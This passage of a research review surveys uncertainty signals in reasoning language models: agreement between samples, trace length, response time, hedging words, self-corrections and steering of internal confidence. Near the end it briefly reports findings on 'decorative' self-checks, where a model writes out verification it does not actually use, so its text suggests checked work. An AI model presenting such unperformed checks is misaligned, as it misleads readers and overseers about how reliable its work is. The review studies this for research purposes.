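Althoubi mainly asks whether reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike. Qwen3 suits this question because the same weights can run with reasoning on or off, whereas separate reasoning and non-reasoning models usually also differ in training data and size. Althoubi ran the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions both ways, along with two reasoning models from the Olmo 3 family and two non-reasoning Gemma 3 models. Each setup answered 1,171 problems eight times at temperature 0.6, for a total of 74,944 samples. The problems came from three sets of free-response mathematics questions (MATH-500, AIME and AMC) and two multiple-choice tests (GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro).

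The collision index measures how alike the errors are. It is the chance that two wrong samples, picked at random from the same problem, give the same answer:

Collision index = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / n(n − 1)

Here n is the number of wrong samples and n_a is the number that give wrong answer a. If C is correct in the earlier example, the seven wrong samples are five As and two Bs, and the index is (5 × 4 + 2 × 1) / (7 × 6) = 22/42, or about 0.52. If A is correct, the wrong samples are two Bs and one C, and the index is 2/6, or about 0.33. Agreement is 0.625 in both cases because it doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

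With reasoning on, the collision index was higher in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five question sets), with a median rise of 0.13. On MATH-500, the index rose from 0.30 to 0.49 for the 32-billion-parameter model, and on GPQA Diamond it rose from 0.65 to 0.77 for the smaller model. The mathematics sets have no answer options, so option order cannot explain the rise on those sets. Althoubi reports that reasoning cut the number of different answers to MATH-500 from 522 to 339 for the smaller model, but that count would have fallen anyway because far fewer samples were wrong.

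The gain in accuracy could also distort the collision index. Computing the index for a problem requires at least two wrong samples, so with reasoning on, the average covers fewer and probably harder problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems where both modes produced at least two errors. One of the ten comparisons was dropped because it had only seven such problems. In all nine that remained, the index was higher with reasoning on, with a median rise of 0.12. Individually, most of these differences could be due to chance, because only three of the nine listed 95% intervals exclude zero, although Althoubi counts four in the text. The main evidence is that all nine differences point the same way, across two sizes of one model family. The wider set of models adds some support, since all four reasoning setups had a higher index on MATH-500 than all four non-reasoning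 ones.

Concentrated errors should make voting less useful. If three of eight samples are right and the other five all differ, voting picks the right answer, but if those five agree, it picks the wrong one. But reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right, from an average of 37% to 14%, with a drop in all ten comparisons. That share includes problems with no right sample, where voting cannot help. The two effects roughly cancelled on MATH-500, where voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of single-sample errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Weighting the votes by confidence did not reliably improve on a plain count.

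Agreement was slightly worse at detecting errors with reasoning on. For the smaller Qwen3 model, the AUROC on MATH-500 was 0.92 with reasoning and 0.95 without, and on the other four question sets combined it was 0.81 with reasoning and 0.87 without. The larger model showed the same pattern, but on individual question sets, agreement was better with reasoning off in only three of the five.

Bahuguna could not explain why agreement between samples failed as a signal of confidence. Althoubi attributes the failure to errors concentrating on the same wrong answer, but this can be only part of the explanation. Bahuguna's two models and those that Tan and colleagues tested had no reasoning mode, yet their errors were already concentrated enough to make agreement unreliable. Even with reasoning off, two wrong answers from Qwen3 8B to the same GPQA Diamond question matched 65% of the time, about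 twice the rate expected if its errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options. Reasoning seems to strengthen a tendency that these models already have.

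## Reasoning length and response time

The length of a reasoning trace can be measured from a single answer, unlike agreement between samples. Devic and colleagues credit Alexandros Dimakis with noticing in 2025 that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer traces when it was wrong. Other researchers confirmed the pattern. But the lengths for right and wrong answers overlap heavily, so the difference in averages may be of little help in judging any one answer. Devic and colleagues therefore measured how well length ranks individual answers and compared it with stated confidence.

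### Length against stated confidence

The study tested six reasoning models, four with 32 billion parameters and two with 7 billion. All six are based on Qwen2.5, a family of open models without reasoning training, so the ordinary Qwen2.5 models serve as a baseline. The ten question sets cover general knowledge, science, medicine and trivia. One set, FolkTexts, consists of prediction questions that nobody could get right every time. The models stated their confidence as a phrase, as a number, or separately for each of five guesses.

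Averaged over question sets and prompts, the AUROC of trace length was within 0.02 to 0.03 of the AUROC of stated confidence for every model, but individual results varied widely. For OpenThinker2, one of the larger models, length had an AUROC of 0.62 on SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions from many fields) and 0.81 on TriviaQA (trivia questions with free-text answers). Length almost always beat stated confidence for this model. It also worked about as well when the prompt asked only for an answer, so the signal does not depend on the model reasoning about its own confidence.

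The two signals were only loosely correlated. Among answers with the same stated confidence, the ones with shorter traces were more often right, which suggests combining the two. Devic and colleagues put both on a common scale by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, then added them, counting a longer trace as less confident:

Combined score = (confidence − average confidence) / SD of confidence − (length − average length) / SD of length

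Suppose a model's answers have an average stated confidence of 85% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and an average length of 3,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,000. An answer with 95% confidence and 4,500 tokens scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. An answer with 85% confidence and 2,000 tokens scores 0 + 1 = 1, so it ranks higher despite its lower stated confidence. The calculation requires a batch of answers to estimate the averages and standard deviations, but it doesn't require knowing which answers are correct.

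Four 32-billion-parameter models, three prompts and ten question sets make 120 cases. The combined score had the highest AUROC in 110 of them.

### Forking tokens

Devic and colleagues explain the signal through forking tokens, which tend to appear where a model spreads its probability over several possible next tokens. At most points in a text, the model puts nearly all its probability on one token, as it does after "12 × 12 =". After "The patient has a fever", it might spread its probability over "and", "but", "so" and "maybe", each of which would take the text in a different direction. To find forking tokens, the analyst averages the entropy of the model's next-token distribution over all the places where a given token could follow, then ranks the tokens by this average. In Skywork-OR1, "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" rank high.

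For the two reasoning models that Devic and colleagues examined, the number of forking tokens in a trace rose and fell with its length. The median rank correlation across the ten question sets was well above 0.8, much higher than in ordinary Qwen2.5. Counting the 50 highest-entropy tokens also predicted errors about as well as length did. Here are the averages for OpenThinker2 over the ten question sets:

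| Signal | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trace length | 0.728 |
| Count of 50 forking tokens | 0.738 |
| Length and count combined | 0.739 |
| Probability of the generated text (internal signal) | 0.744 |

Adding length to the count of high-entropy tokens barely helped, so the two carry nearly the same information, but it is harder to say which explains the other. A model may write more because it keeps reaching points where it could go several ways, but a longer trace also tends to contain more high-entropy tokens simply because it has more tokens. Devic and colleagues added tokens to the count one at a time, starting with the highest entropy, and the AUROC rose until it matched that of length. This fits their explanation that high-entropy tokens account for the effect of length. The AUROC would also rise this way if only length mattered, because a count that includes more tokens comes closer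 to measuring length.

Some separate evidence links longer reasoning to internal uncertainty. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. Reasoning raised the probabilities these models gave to the tokens of their final answer, whether or not the answer was right. But on average, these probabilities were lower after longer traces.

### Length and difficulty

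Hard questions take more steps and produce more errors, so reasoning length might predict errors only because it tracks difficulty. Devic and colleagues checked this with 10,000 mathematics problems that GPT-4o had sorted into difficulty levels. OpenThinker2 got 86% of them right, and its correct traces got longer as difficulty increased. But within each level, both trace length and stated confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance.

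The check relies on difficulty levels assigned by GPT-4o. Two problems at the same level may still differ a lot in difficulty for OpenThinker2, and reasoning length could reflect that difference. This matters for explaining the signal but not much for using it, since a user wants to know which questions were hard for the model that answered them.

Human response times measure a problem's difficulty independently of any language model. A team led by the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko compared them with the length of models' reasoning traces in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, published in PNAS in November 2025, according to MIT News. Trace length predicted how long people took, both within and across problem types. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) cites correlations of 0.34 to 0.89 between trace length and average human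 response times across seven reasoning tasks, including arithmetic, syllogisms and formal logic.

Question length could explain some of this agreement, because longer questions take people longer to read and may also lead a model to write more. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), question length alone correlated at 0.67 with human response time. After the experimenters controlled for question length, there was still a clear link between human times and the number of reasoning tokens used by GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, varied the reasoning-effort setting of two GPT-OSS models and found that the match with human times did not depend on it.

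Reasoning length doesn't match human response time on every task. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) used 50 invented words and found no general correspondence between the number of tokens reasoning models generated for a word and the time people needed. Only o4-mini showed signs of a link. This may be because judging an invented word probably involves little step-by-step work for the reasoning trace to record.

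These comparisons support the idea that trace length follows difficulty. They are weaker evidence about errors, because a correlation across problems does not show that the longer of two attempts at the same problem is more likely to be wrong. Pew found that extra time on a given question usually helps people.

### Reasoning training or the type of task

Devic and colleagues conclude that length becomes a useful signal only after reasoning training. Althoubi gives their AUROCs as 0.56 to 0.60 for ordinary models and 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning models. Althoubi recorded a prediction of the same contrast before running the analysis, but the prediction failed. On the free-response mathematics problems of MATH-500, length had an average AUROC of 0.872 in the four reasoning setups and 0.878 in the four non-reasoning ones. The highest AUROC, 0.929, came from Gemma 3 27B, which has had no reasoning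 training.

Althoubi attributes the disagreement to answer format:

| Answer format | Question sets | AUROC of length |
|---|---|---|
| Free response | MATH-500, AIME, AMC | 0.757 to 0.965 |
| Multiple choice | GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro | 0.521 to 0.798 |

All the figures that Althoubi quotes from Devic and colleagues fall within the multiple-choice range. On this account, any model writes more for harder competition mathematics problems, but its responses to knowledge questions barely vary in length.

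The difference may not be due to format, though. All the free-response problems in this comparison are mathematics, so format and subject change together. Lucky guesses also lower the highest AUROC that any signal can reach on multiple-choice questions, so part of the gap between the two ranges is unrelated to length.

In the results of Devic and colleagues, free response alone did not make length informative on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and NonambigQA. For Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary model without reasoning training, length had an AUROC of only 0.54 on TriviaQA and 0.43, worse than chance, on NonambigQA. For OpenThinker2, a reasoning model, the figures were 0.81 and 0.75. OpenThinker2 is also more than four times larger, so training may not explain the whole difference. But the contrast suggests that length is informative when the model has something to work through. An ordinary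 model works through a mathematics problem in steps, but it can answer a trivia question in a few words whether or not it knows the answer. A reasoning model writes a trace for both. Reasoning training therefore seems unnecessary for length to be informative on mathematics, but it may be what makes length informative on factual questions.

### Unfamiliar question sets

A signal that works on one set of questions may fail on another. Althoubi treated MATH-500 as the familiar set and compared each signal's AUROC there with its AUROC on the other four sets. The AUROC for length fell in all eight setups, by 0.079 to 0.220. This was the largest drop of any signal in six setups and within 0.003 of the largest in the other two. Agreement also got worse in seven setups, while the probability of the generated text became a better signal in six.

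"Unfamiliar" suits a trained probe better than it suits length, because a probe learns from MATH-500 and is then tested on new questions, while raw length involves no learning. The drop for length means only that it separates right answers from wrong ones less well on the other four datasets, two of which are multiple choice. The highest multiple-choice AUROC for length (0.798) is below the lowest on MATH-500 (0.838), so the change of format must account for some of the drop. The grader also marked an answer as wrong if it could not match it to one of the options, and these answers tended to be long. That makes length look better on multiple choice than it is, so the true drop may be larger.

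Length is also a less reliable signal of uncertainty where a model makes many errors. The models that Devic and colleagues tested ranged in accuracy from 37% to 90% across the ten question sets, and both length and stated confidence had lower AUROC on the hardest subsets. An earlier study by Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found length to be a weaker signal, but Devic and colleagues point out that this study covered only two models and two question sets, and that accuracy on one of those sets was below 10%.

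### Lengthening a trace without changing the answer

Devic and colleagues tested six models, all from the Qwen2.5 family, so their result might have been specific to that family. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) tested three newer reasoning models from different developers on a mix of mathematics, trivia and multiple-choice questions. The number of generated tokens had an AUROC of 0.70 for Gemma 4 and 0.68 for both Qwen3.5 and Magistral. On all four question sets, the median trace was longer for wrong answers than for right ones, by a factor of 1.3 to 4.8.

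Braun and colleagues then tested how much of the success of other uncertainty scores comes from length. They divided the answers into ten groups of similar length, calculated the AUROC within each group and averaged the results. The AUROC for length itself necessarily fell, from 0.686 to 0.524, because little variation in length remains within a group. TokUR, which reruns the model with small random changes to its weights and measures how far its predictions shift, fell from 0.696 to 0.602, so a good part of its apparent performance came from tracking how much the model wrote. Semantic entropy fell only slightly, from 0.678 to 0.660.

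Grouping answers by length still relies on traces that the models produced naturally, in which length and doubt may go together. To separate the two, Braun and colleagues lengthened the traces themselves. They asked Gemma 4 to answer 24 short factual questions, such as what colour snow is, and recorded its answers with an empty reasoning trace. Then they filled the trace with counting ("1, 2, 3, 4" and so on), up to 20,000 tokens, and placed the same answer after it. At each length, they confirmed that this answer was still the model's most probable continuation.

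The counting was filler that gave the model no reason to be more or less sure, so a good measure of uncertainty should have stayed level. Scores that sum a quantity over all tokens, including TokUR, rose steadily because each number in the count added a little. Scores that average over tokens drifted towards the value typical of counting, because the counting tokens soon outnumbered the rest. The probability of the first token hardly changed.

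Trace length varied from zero to 20,000 tokens while the answers and their correctness stayed the same. Length therefore predicts errors only when the model writes more for a reason connected to its chance of being wrong. Natural traces seem to meet that condition often enough to give AUROCs around 0.7, but a prompt that asks for thorough working, or a model with a wordy style, could break the connection. Typical lengths also differ between models, as Braun and colleagues saw on TriviaQA, so a token cutoff chosen for one model won't suit another.

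### Response time as a noisy measure of length

Where a company hides the reasoning trace, a user can still time the response:

Response time ≈ waiting + prompt processing + (tokens generated / tokens per second)

Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024), in *Time Will Tell*, explain why the last term usually dominates. A model processes the whole prompt in parallel, which is quick, but generates its output one token at a time, at a nearly constant rate. At 100 tokens a second, a response of 2,000 tokens takes 20 seconds and one of 6,000 takes 60, ignoring the other two terms.

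Several things can upset this neat relation:

- **Server load.** Suppose the shorter response has to wait 15 seconds for a free machine and then runs at 50 tokens a second. It takes 55 seconds, almost as long as the response with three times as many tokens.
- **Batching.** Servers generate text for many users at once. A larger batch uses the hardware more efficiently but usually gives each user fewer tokens per second, so the speed changes with the number of other people using the service.
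- **Speculative decoding.** A small, fast model drafts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them in one step and keeps those it accepts. Predictable text passes the check more often and so comes out faster. If routine working runs at 150 tokens a second and unpredictable working at 75, then 6,000 tokens of the first and 3,000 of the second both take 40 seconds. The time then says less about length, although the slowdown on unpredictable text might itself carry some information about uncertainty.

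Response time can reveal a lot about response length under good conditions. Zhang and colleagues tested whether an eavesdropper could learn about encrypted responses from their timing. In one test, GPT-4o sorted texts into categories and explained its choices, and the explanations were longer for some categories than for others. An attacker who knew the exact number of tokens could identify the category 86.9% of the time. An attacker who had only the response time, measured over the internet, could do so 74.7% of the time.

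*The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend* (2026) reports correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 between output length and elapsed time on programming tasks when the setup stayed the same, and 0.87 across all setups. The correlation across setups is lower partly because models run at different speeds. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 produced about 115 tokens a second and its smaller Haiku 5.5 about 244, so a 20-second response is about 2,300 tokens from Opus and 4,900 from Haiku.

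Response time can depend more on a model's settings than on the question. In *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026), GPT-5's median time to first token rose from 0.9 seconds at minimal reasoning effort to 22.3 seconds at high effort. Heavy traffic also adds noise. *Anchor and Check* (2026), which timed models with one request running at a time, notes that times in production differ because of queues, rate limits and shared capacity.

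A user can remove some of this noise if the service sends text as the model generates it. *Beneath the Tokens* (2026) records when the first and last pieces of output arrive, and the interval between them excludes both waiting and prompt processing. This doesn't help when the company hides the trace completely, because the reasoning ends before the first visible token appears.

### Direct tests of response time

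Few studies have tested whether response time predicts errors. Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams*, gave four reasoning models 433 multiple-choice questions in electrical and computer engineering, once in Persian and once in English. They ran all the models through the website of Perplexity, an AI search company, in October 2025. Every model took longer over the questions it got wrong:

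| Model | Median time, right answers | Median time, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51.7 s | 89.1 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.2 s | 59.7 s |
| Grok 4 | 24.3 s | 94.3 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.2 s | 67.8 s |

These differences are large, given that the times include queues and possibly web searches. But many of the questions came with a circuit diagram or other figure, which made them slower to answer and harder. Grok 4 took a median of 17 seconds on questions without a figure and got 82% of them right, compared with 134 seconds and 56% on questions with one. Much of the gap in its response times between right and wrong answers may therefore come from the figures, and a user can see whether a question has a figure without timing anything. Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad do not compare right and wrong answers within each type of question, but they published every answer with its response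 time, so other researchers could.

Nguyen, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models*, found smaller differences on 1,766 multiple-choice questions about oral surgery. For three systems with deeper reasoning (OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the slower mode of Microsoft Copilot), right answers took a median of 2 to 3 seconds and wrong answers took about half a second longer. GPT-4o and Copilot's quick mode showed no difference. This is expected if response time reflects length, because the prompt forbade explanations, so the length of responses from models without a reasoning trace could hardly vary.

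Nguyen and colleagues sent the questions in batches of ten and timed each batch, so their measurements can't link a time to a single answer. A slow time may only mean that the batch contained several hard questions. Their significance tests also appear to treat the ten answers in a batch as separate measurements, which would make the differences look more certain than they are.

*Prompt-dependent performance of multimodal AI model in oral diagnosis* found that neither response time nor token count predicted whether the model's first diagnosis was correct. The outputs were short, averaging about 70 to 150 tokens depending on the prompt, so length had little room to vary. The reported times are also hard to believe, since 72 tokens in 35 milliseconds would mean more than 2,000 tokens a second.

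Neither of the two exam studies reports an AUROC for response time or compares response time with the underlying token counts. The studies suggest that slow answers from reasoning models warrant more caution, but they do not show how much of the information about errors in trace length remains when a user can measure only response time.

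## Hedging words and self-corrections

Hedges and self-corrections are harder to classify as implicit or explicit signals than trace length and response time, because they are part of what the model writes. If a model writes "I think it is Paris" rather than "It is Paris" only when it is unsure, "I think" reports its uncertainty. But the phrase may be a habit of speech that the model puts in front of most claims because people often do. The sentence looks the same in both cases, so only a comparison across many answers can show how closely the phrase tracks the model's uncertainty.

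A hedge is stated confidence if the model was instructed to hedge when unsure, and an implicit cue if the model hedges unprompted. A hedge in the final answer is meant for the reader, but one in the reasoning trace is a by-product of working something out, and the model may have resolved the doubt by the time it answers.

### Hedges in final answers

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, studied unprompted hedges in the answers of five open-weight models. They asked 142 factual questions in two versions, one complete and one with a key detail missing. For example, a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two raters coded the wording of the answers.

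Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones, so a hedge did indicate a higher risk of error. But 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge, ranging from 61% for Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super. Using hedges to distinguish wrong answers from right ones gave an AUROC of only 0.56, mostly because about 70% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer were tied, with a hedge in both or in neither.

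Removing the key detail from a question barely changed how often the models hedged their wrong answers. The models asked for clarification or declined on about a third of the incomplete questions. When they did answer, their error rate was 52.0%, compared with 39.1% on complete questions. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of those to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 27 of 471 answers to incomplete questions stated an assumption or noted that something was missing.

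The set-up may have discouraged hedging, since the prompt asked for concise answers and the models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. The coding also put "likely" and "generally" in the same category as plain statements, so some of the 75.3% may contain words that other researchers would call hedges. The raters agreed only moderately about wording at first, but reached full agreement after rereading the definitions and scoring the answers again.

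*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) separates more levels of wording. It concerns systems that combine a model's own knowledge with outside documents, and it groups the claims that come from the model's knowledge by how the model phrased them:

| Wording | Qwen, share right | Llama, share right |
|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 79.9% | 70.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 41.7% | 51.2% |
| "not sure", "possibly" | 28.3% | 30.0% |
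| None of these | 58.7% | 61.1% |

Answers with more confident phrases were right more often, but Qwen used none of these phrases in 67% of its answers and Llama used none in 29%. The answers without these phrases were right about as often as each model's answers overall (62% for Qwen and 60% for Llama). The absence of a hedge is therefore not a sign of confidence.

Models hedge more informatively when asked to. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on people's ratings to convert hedged sentences into confidence scores, then compared a plain prompt with one that told models to hedge when uncertain. The hedging prompt raised AUROC in all nine combinations of three models (GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B) and three sets of factual questions. For Qwen3-235B on PopQA, AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.71. Some of the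 gain may come from models declining to answer more often, because a refusal counted as zero confidence.

For GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss-120b, numerical confidence separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as the requested hedges did on all three question sets, but the hedges had a lower calibration error on two of them. The models evidently have more information about their likely errors than their default wording conveys.

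### How readers respond to hedges

A hedge is useful only if readers act on it, but acting on it can backfire if the model's hedges are misplaced. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a puzzle in which a person tells an AI system which piece to place but can't see which one it picks. They showed 210 people recorded exchanges and asked them to judge the system's choices. With the original messages, participants accepted 78% of wrong placements and could not distinguish them from correct ones.

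The experimenters then added a precise description of the chosen piece to each message, and a hedge to messages about placements they knew were wrong. Participants' acceptance of wrong placements fell to 36%, while they still accepted 74% of right ones.

A deployed system has no record of which of its choices are wrong, so the experimenters also tried a realistic version. They asked the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added hedges where its estimates were most spread out. This signal had an AUROC of about 0.55, close to what Sadi and colleagues found for unprompted hedges. Poelitz and colleagues report that such hedges can do more harm than good, because people defer to them without making better decisions.

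### Hedges in the reasoning trace

A reasoning trace gives a model more room to express doubt, and also to resolve it. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, try to capture both by comparing the number of hedges with the number of explicit checks, such as "let me verify":

Hedge-to-verify ratio = hedges / (checks + 1)

A trace with six hedges and two checks scores 6/3 = 2. With five checks it would score 6/6 = 1, which counts as less uncertain because the model has checked more of what it hedged. Adding 1 to the number of checks avoids division by zero when there are none.

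Models express doubt in different words, so each needs its own word list. Pandey and colleagues asked four language models to list words for doubting and for checking, and kept those that most of them agreed on. They then searched 90 traces from each model under test for phrases with similar meanings. This requires no answer key, but someone has to set cutoffs for how similar a phrase must be. When Pandey and colleagues scaled these cutoffs up and down by as much as half, the AUROC of the ratio varied by 0.126.

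They tested seven reasoning models on three question sets: GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. Here are the averages over the 21 combinations:

| Signal | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trace length | 0.696 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.741 |
| Stated confidence | 0.745 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio | 0.751 |
| Length and stated confidence | 0.775 |
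| Ratio and stated confidence | 0.790 |

The ratio did about as well as stated confidence, and the two worked better together. It is less certain that stated confidence works better with the ratio than with length. The combination with the ratio did better in 12 of the 21 cases and worse in nine, which could easily be chance. It did better in nine of the 12 cases where the full trace was available, but worse in six of the nine where the company shows only a summary of the reasoning.

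Traces with no hedges made up 25.4% of the total, and 96.1% of their answers were right. The reported overall accuracy implies that about 75% of the other answers were right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast produced 60% of the hedge-free traces, but both show only summaries of their reasoning, which may leave out hedges. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced only seven hedge-free traces, and three of those had wrong answers.

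Pandey and colleagues also rechecked the 54 hedge-free answers marked wrong and judged only eight to be real errors, which would raise the accuracy to 99.4%. But they did not recheck the answers marked right, so the recheck could only raise the accuracy.

### Hedge counts and length

A hedge count may predict errors only because longer traces have room for more hedges. Althoubi tested this with a count of expressions such as "maybe", "perhaps" and "wait". For Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, the count had an AUROC of 0.807 on MATH-500 mathematics problems. After Althoubi regressed trace length out of the count, the AUROC fell to 0.474.

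Residualising removes from one measurement whatever another can predict, as in Kumaran's analysis of confidence ratings. Suppose traces of 6,000 tokens typically contain 25 hedges. A trace of that length with 30 hedges then scores +5, and one with 20 scores −5, even if both contain far more hedges than a typical short trace. Althoubi applied the same idea to ranks instead of raw counts. Having more hedges than expected for the trace's length barely predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.474. Dividing the number of hedges by length left a weak signal, with an AUROC of 0.611.

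Althoubi found that hedge counts added no information beyond length on these problems, and concludes that they are only a proxy for length. But, as with forking tokens, doubt may cause both the hedges and the length. If a model writes "maybe" and then explores an alternative for 500 tokens, controlling for length also removes the effect of the doubt that led to the extra text. The result therefore does not show that hedges are unrelated to doubt.

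Residualising can also create patterns, as it may have done with Gemma 4's near-constant confidence figures. For Gemma 3 12B, it lowered the AUROC of the hedge count from 0.467 to 0.148, probably because the hedge count varied so little that the remainder was mostly length with its sign reversed. Length had an AUROC of 0.893 for this model, so its reverse would score 0.107. This explanation is more likely than extra hedges being a strong sign of a right answer.

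The objection applies less to the hedge-to-verify ratio, because longer traces also contain more checks. Suppose a model writes one hedge every 500 tokens and one check every 1,000, however sure it is. The ratio, which adds one to the number of checks, is 2/2 = 1 at 1,000 tokens, 10/6 = 1.67 at 5,000 and 40/21 = 1.90 at 20,000. It therefore rises with length but levels off in long traces.

The test for hedge-free traces does not account for trace length. If hedges occur at random once every 500 tokens on average, 37% of 500-token traces will contain none, but fewer than 2% of 2,000-token traces will. Some of the 96.1% accuracy may therefore reflect short traces on easy questions.

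In Pandey and colleagues' results, the ratio had a higher AUROC than length in 15 of the 21 combinations, including ten of the 12 with full traces. This suggests that the ratio contains some information that length does not, since a noisy substitute for length should usually do worse than length. But they describe all three question sets as multiple choice, where length tends to be a weaker signal than on free-response mathematics. Neither they nor Althoubi residualised the ratio on length, which would be a more direct test.

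### Changes of mind, routine checks and decoration

Self-correction markers are also ambiguous, because "wait" can introduce a change of mind or a routine check. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes the two by finding the point in a trace where the probability of the answer jumps. A "wait" before the jump usually extends or reconsiders the reasoning, while one after it usually comes when the model has already reached its solution and is double-checking or restating it. Only the earlier kind seems likely to signal doubt, but a reader who sees just the text can't locate the jump.

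Once a model has written down an answer, further reflection rarely changes it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used a language model to find every point where a trace reached a possible answer, then compared each answer with the next. More than 90% of the reflections between answers left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

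These figures do not cover slips that a model catches before it first writes down an answer, so self-correction may be more useful than they suggest. They are still evidence against reading every "wait" as a sign of trouble. Kang and colleagues also found that models reflected more often on the easier problem sets. When a user compares questions of different difficulty, counting reflections after the first answer could therefore wrongly suggest that the model is less certain about the easier ones.

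Real changes of approach are rarer and more informative. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) examined over a million traces from small Qwen2.5 and Llama models during training on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. They used GPT-4o to identify traces in which the model switched strategies, not just wrote "wait". This happened in about 6.3% of traces, which were usually less accurate than the rest. The switch did not necessarily cause the errors, since a model may switch because its first approach is already failing. A switch can still warn the user that an answer is less reliable, but switches are too rare to catch most errors.

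Reconsidering can help when an external cue prompts it at the right time. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro cued the models to reconsider and redo answers with high token entropy, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 8.41 percentage points. The models' spontaneous changes of strategy did not reliably help even when entropy was high, so they were not happening at good moments.

Some written self-checks have no effect on the answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) calls these steps decorative. In one test, a model wrote out self-checks but did not use them, and it gave wrong answers every time. Its accuracy improved when the experimenters changed its hidden states to make it use the checks. A reader who saw only the text would have thought the model had verified its work.

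A model can be somewhat uncertain when it begins a reflection that only confirms its earlier work. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the first words of such reflections tend to have lower probabilities than the first words of other reflections. The paper suggests this may be because the model is undecided about whether to stop or check again. If so, "wait" would express uncertainty about whether to stop rather than about the answer.

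### Backtracking and internal confidence

A more direct way to test whether "wait" reflects doubt is to change the model's internal confidence and see whether it backtracks more. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) did this with three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. They first looked for every sentence in a trace that proposed an answer. Traces contained about eight proposals on average, but about 87% of traces proposed only one distinct answer. A word such as "Wait", "But" or "Hmm" followed at least half of the earlier proposals, but at most about 2% of the final ones.

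Cheng and colleagues asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9 at each proposal. They averaged the hidden states for high and low ratings separately, and used the difference between the two averages as a "confidence direction". Adding this direction to the hidden state should make the model more confident, and subtracting it should make the model less confident.

Subtracting the direction just after a proposal raised the probability that the next word would be a backtracking word by 36 to 42 percentage points, and adding it lowered that probability by 22 to 34 points. The effect persisted when the experimenters kept changing the hidden state as the model continued from an early proposal. Adding the direction shortened the rest of the trace by 1,323 tokens on average, with about four fewer proposals, while subtracting it added 2,511 tokens and nearly five proposals. Accuracy changed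 little.

The internal state behind stated confidence can therefore also affect backtracking and trace length. But Cheng and colleagues caution that steering a model this way does not prove that it uses the direction as much without steering. In unsteered traces, confidence ratings correlated at only 0.15 with whether the model stopped at a proposal, although the maximum possible was about 0.59 because so few proposals are final. Some traces also ended with the model giving up and settling for an answer, so stopping doesn't always mean that the model is confident.

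A hedge in a reasoning trace can prompt the model to reconsider its answer as well as reflect doubt. When Cheng and colleagues replaced a model's final proposal with a hedged version of the same answer, the probability of a backtracking word rose by about 30 percentage points. Replacing an earlier proposal with a confident version did much less to prevent backtracking.

### Hedges compared with other confidence measures

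If hedges in a trace express a model's internal confidence, the wording should become more or less decisive as that confidence changes. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this on seven models and five question sets. They had a language model score how decisive each step of a trace sounded, from 0 to 1, and compared the score with three measures of internal confidence. One draws on hidden states, one on token probabilities, and one on how often the model writes a consistent step when it starts again from the same point. The faithfulness of a step is:

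Faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − internal confidence|

A step scores 0.7 if its wording rates 0.9 for decisiveness and the internal measure is 0.6. For two of the models, DeepSeek-R1-8B and QwQ-32B, average scores across the question sets ranged from 0.66 to 0.78, depending on the internal measure. These averages are hard to interpret because the scales are partly arbitrary. The token-probability measure, for instance, has no natural upper limit, so Gani and colleagues divide it by 8 and cap the result at 1.

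In a comparison of models before and after reasoning training, the training did not by itself make the models' wording more faithful to their confidence. Prompts that had improved faithfulness in ordinary models mostly failed to help reasoning models.

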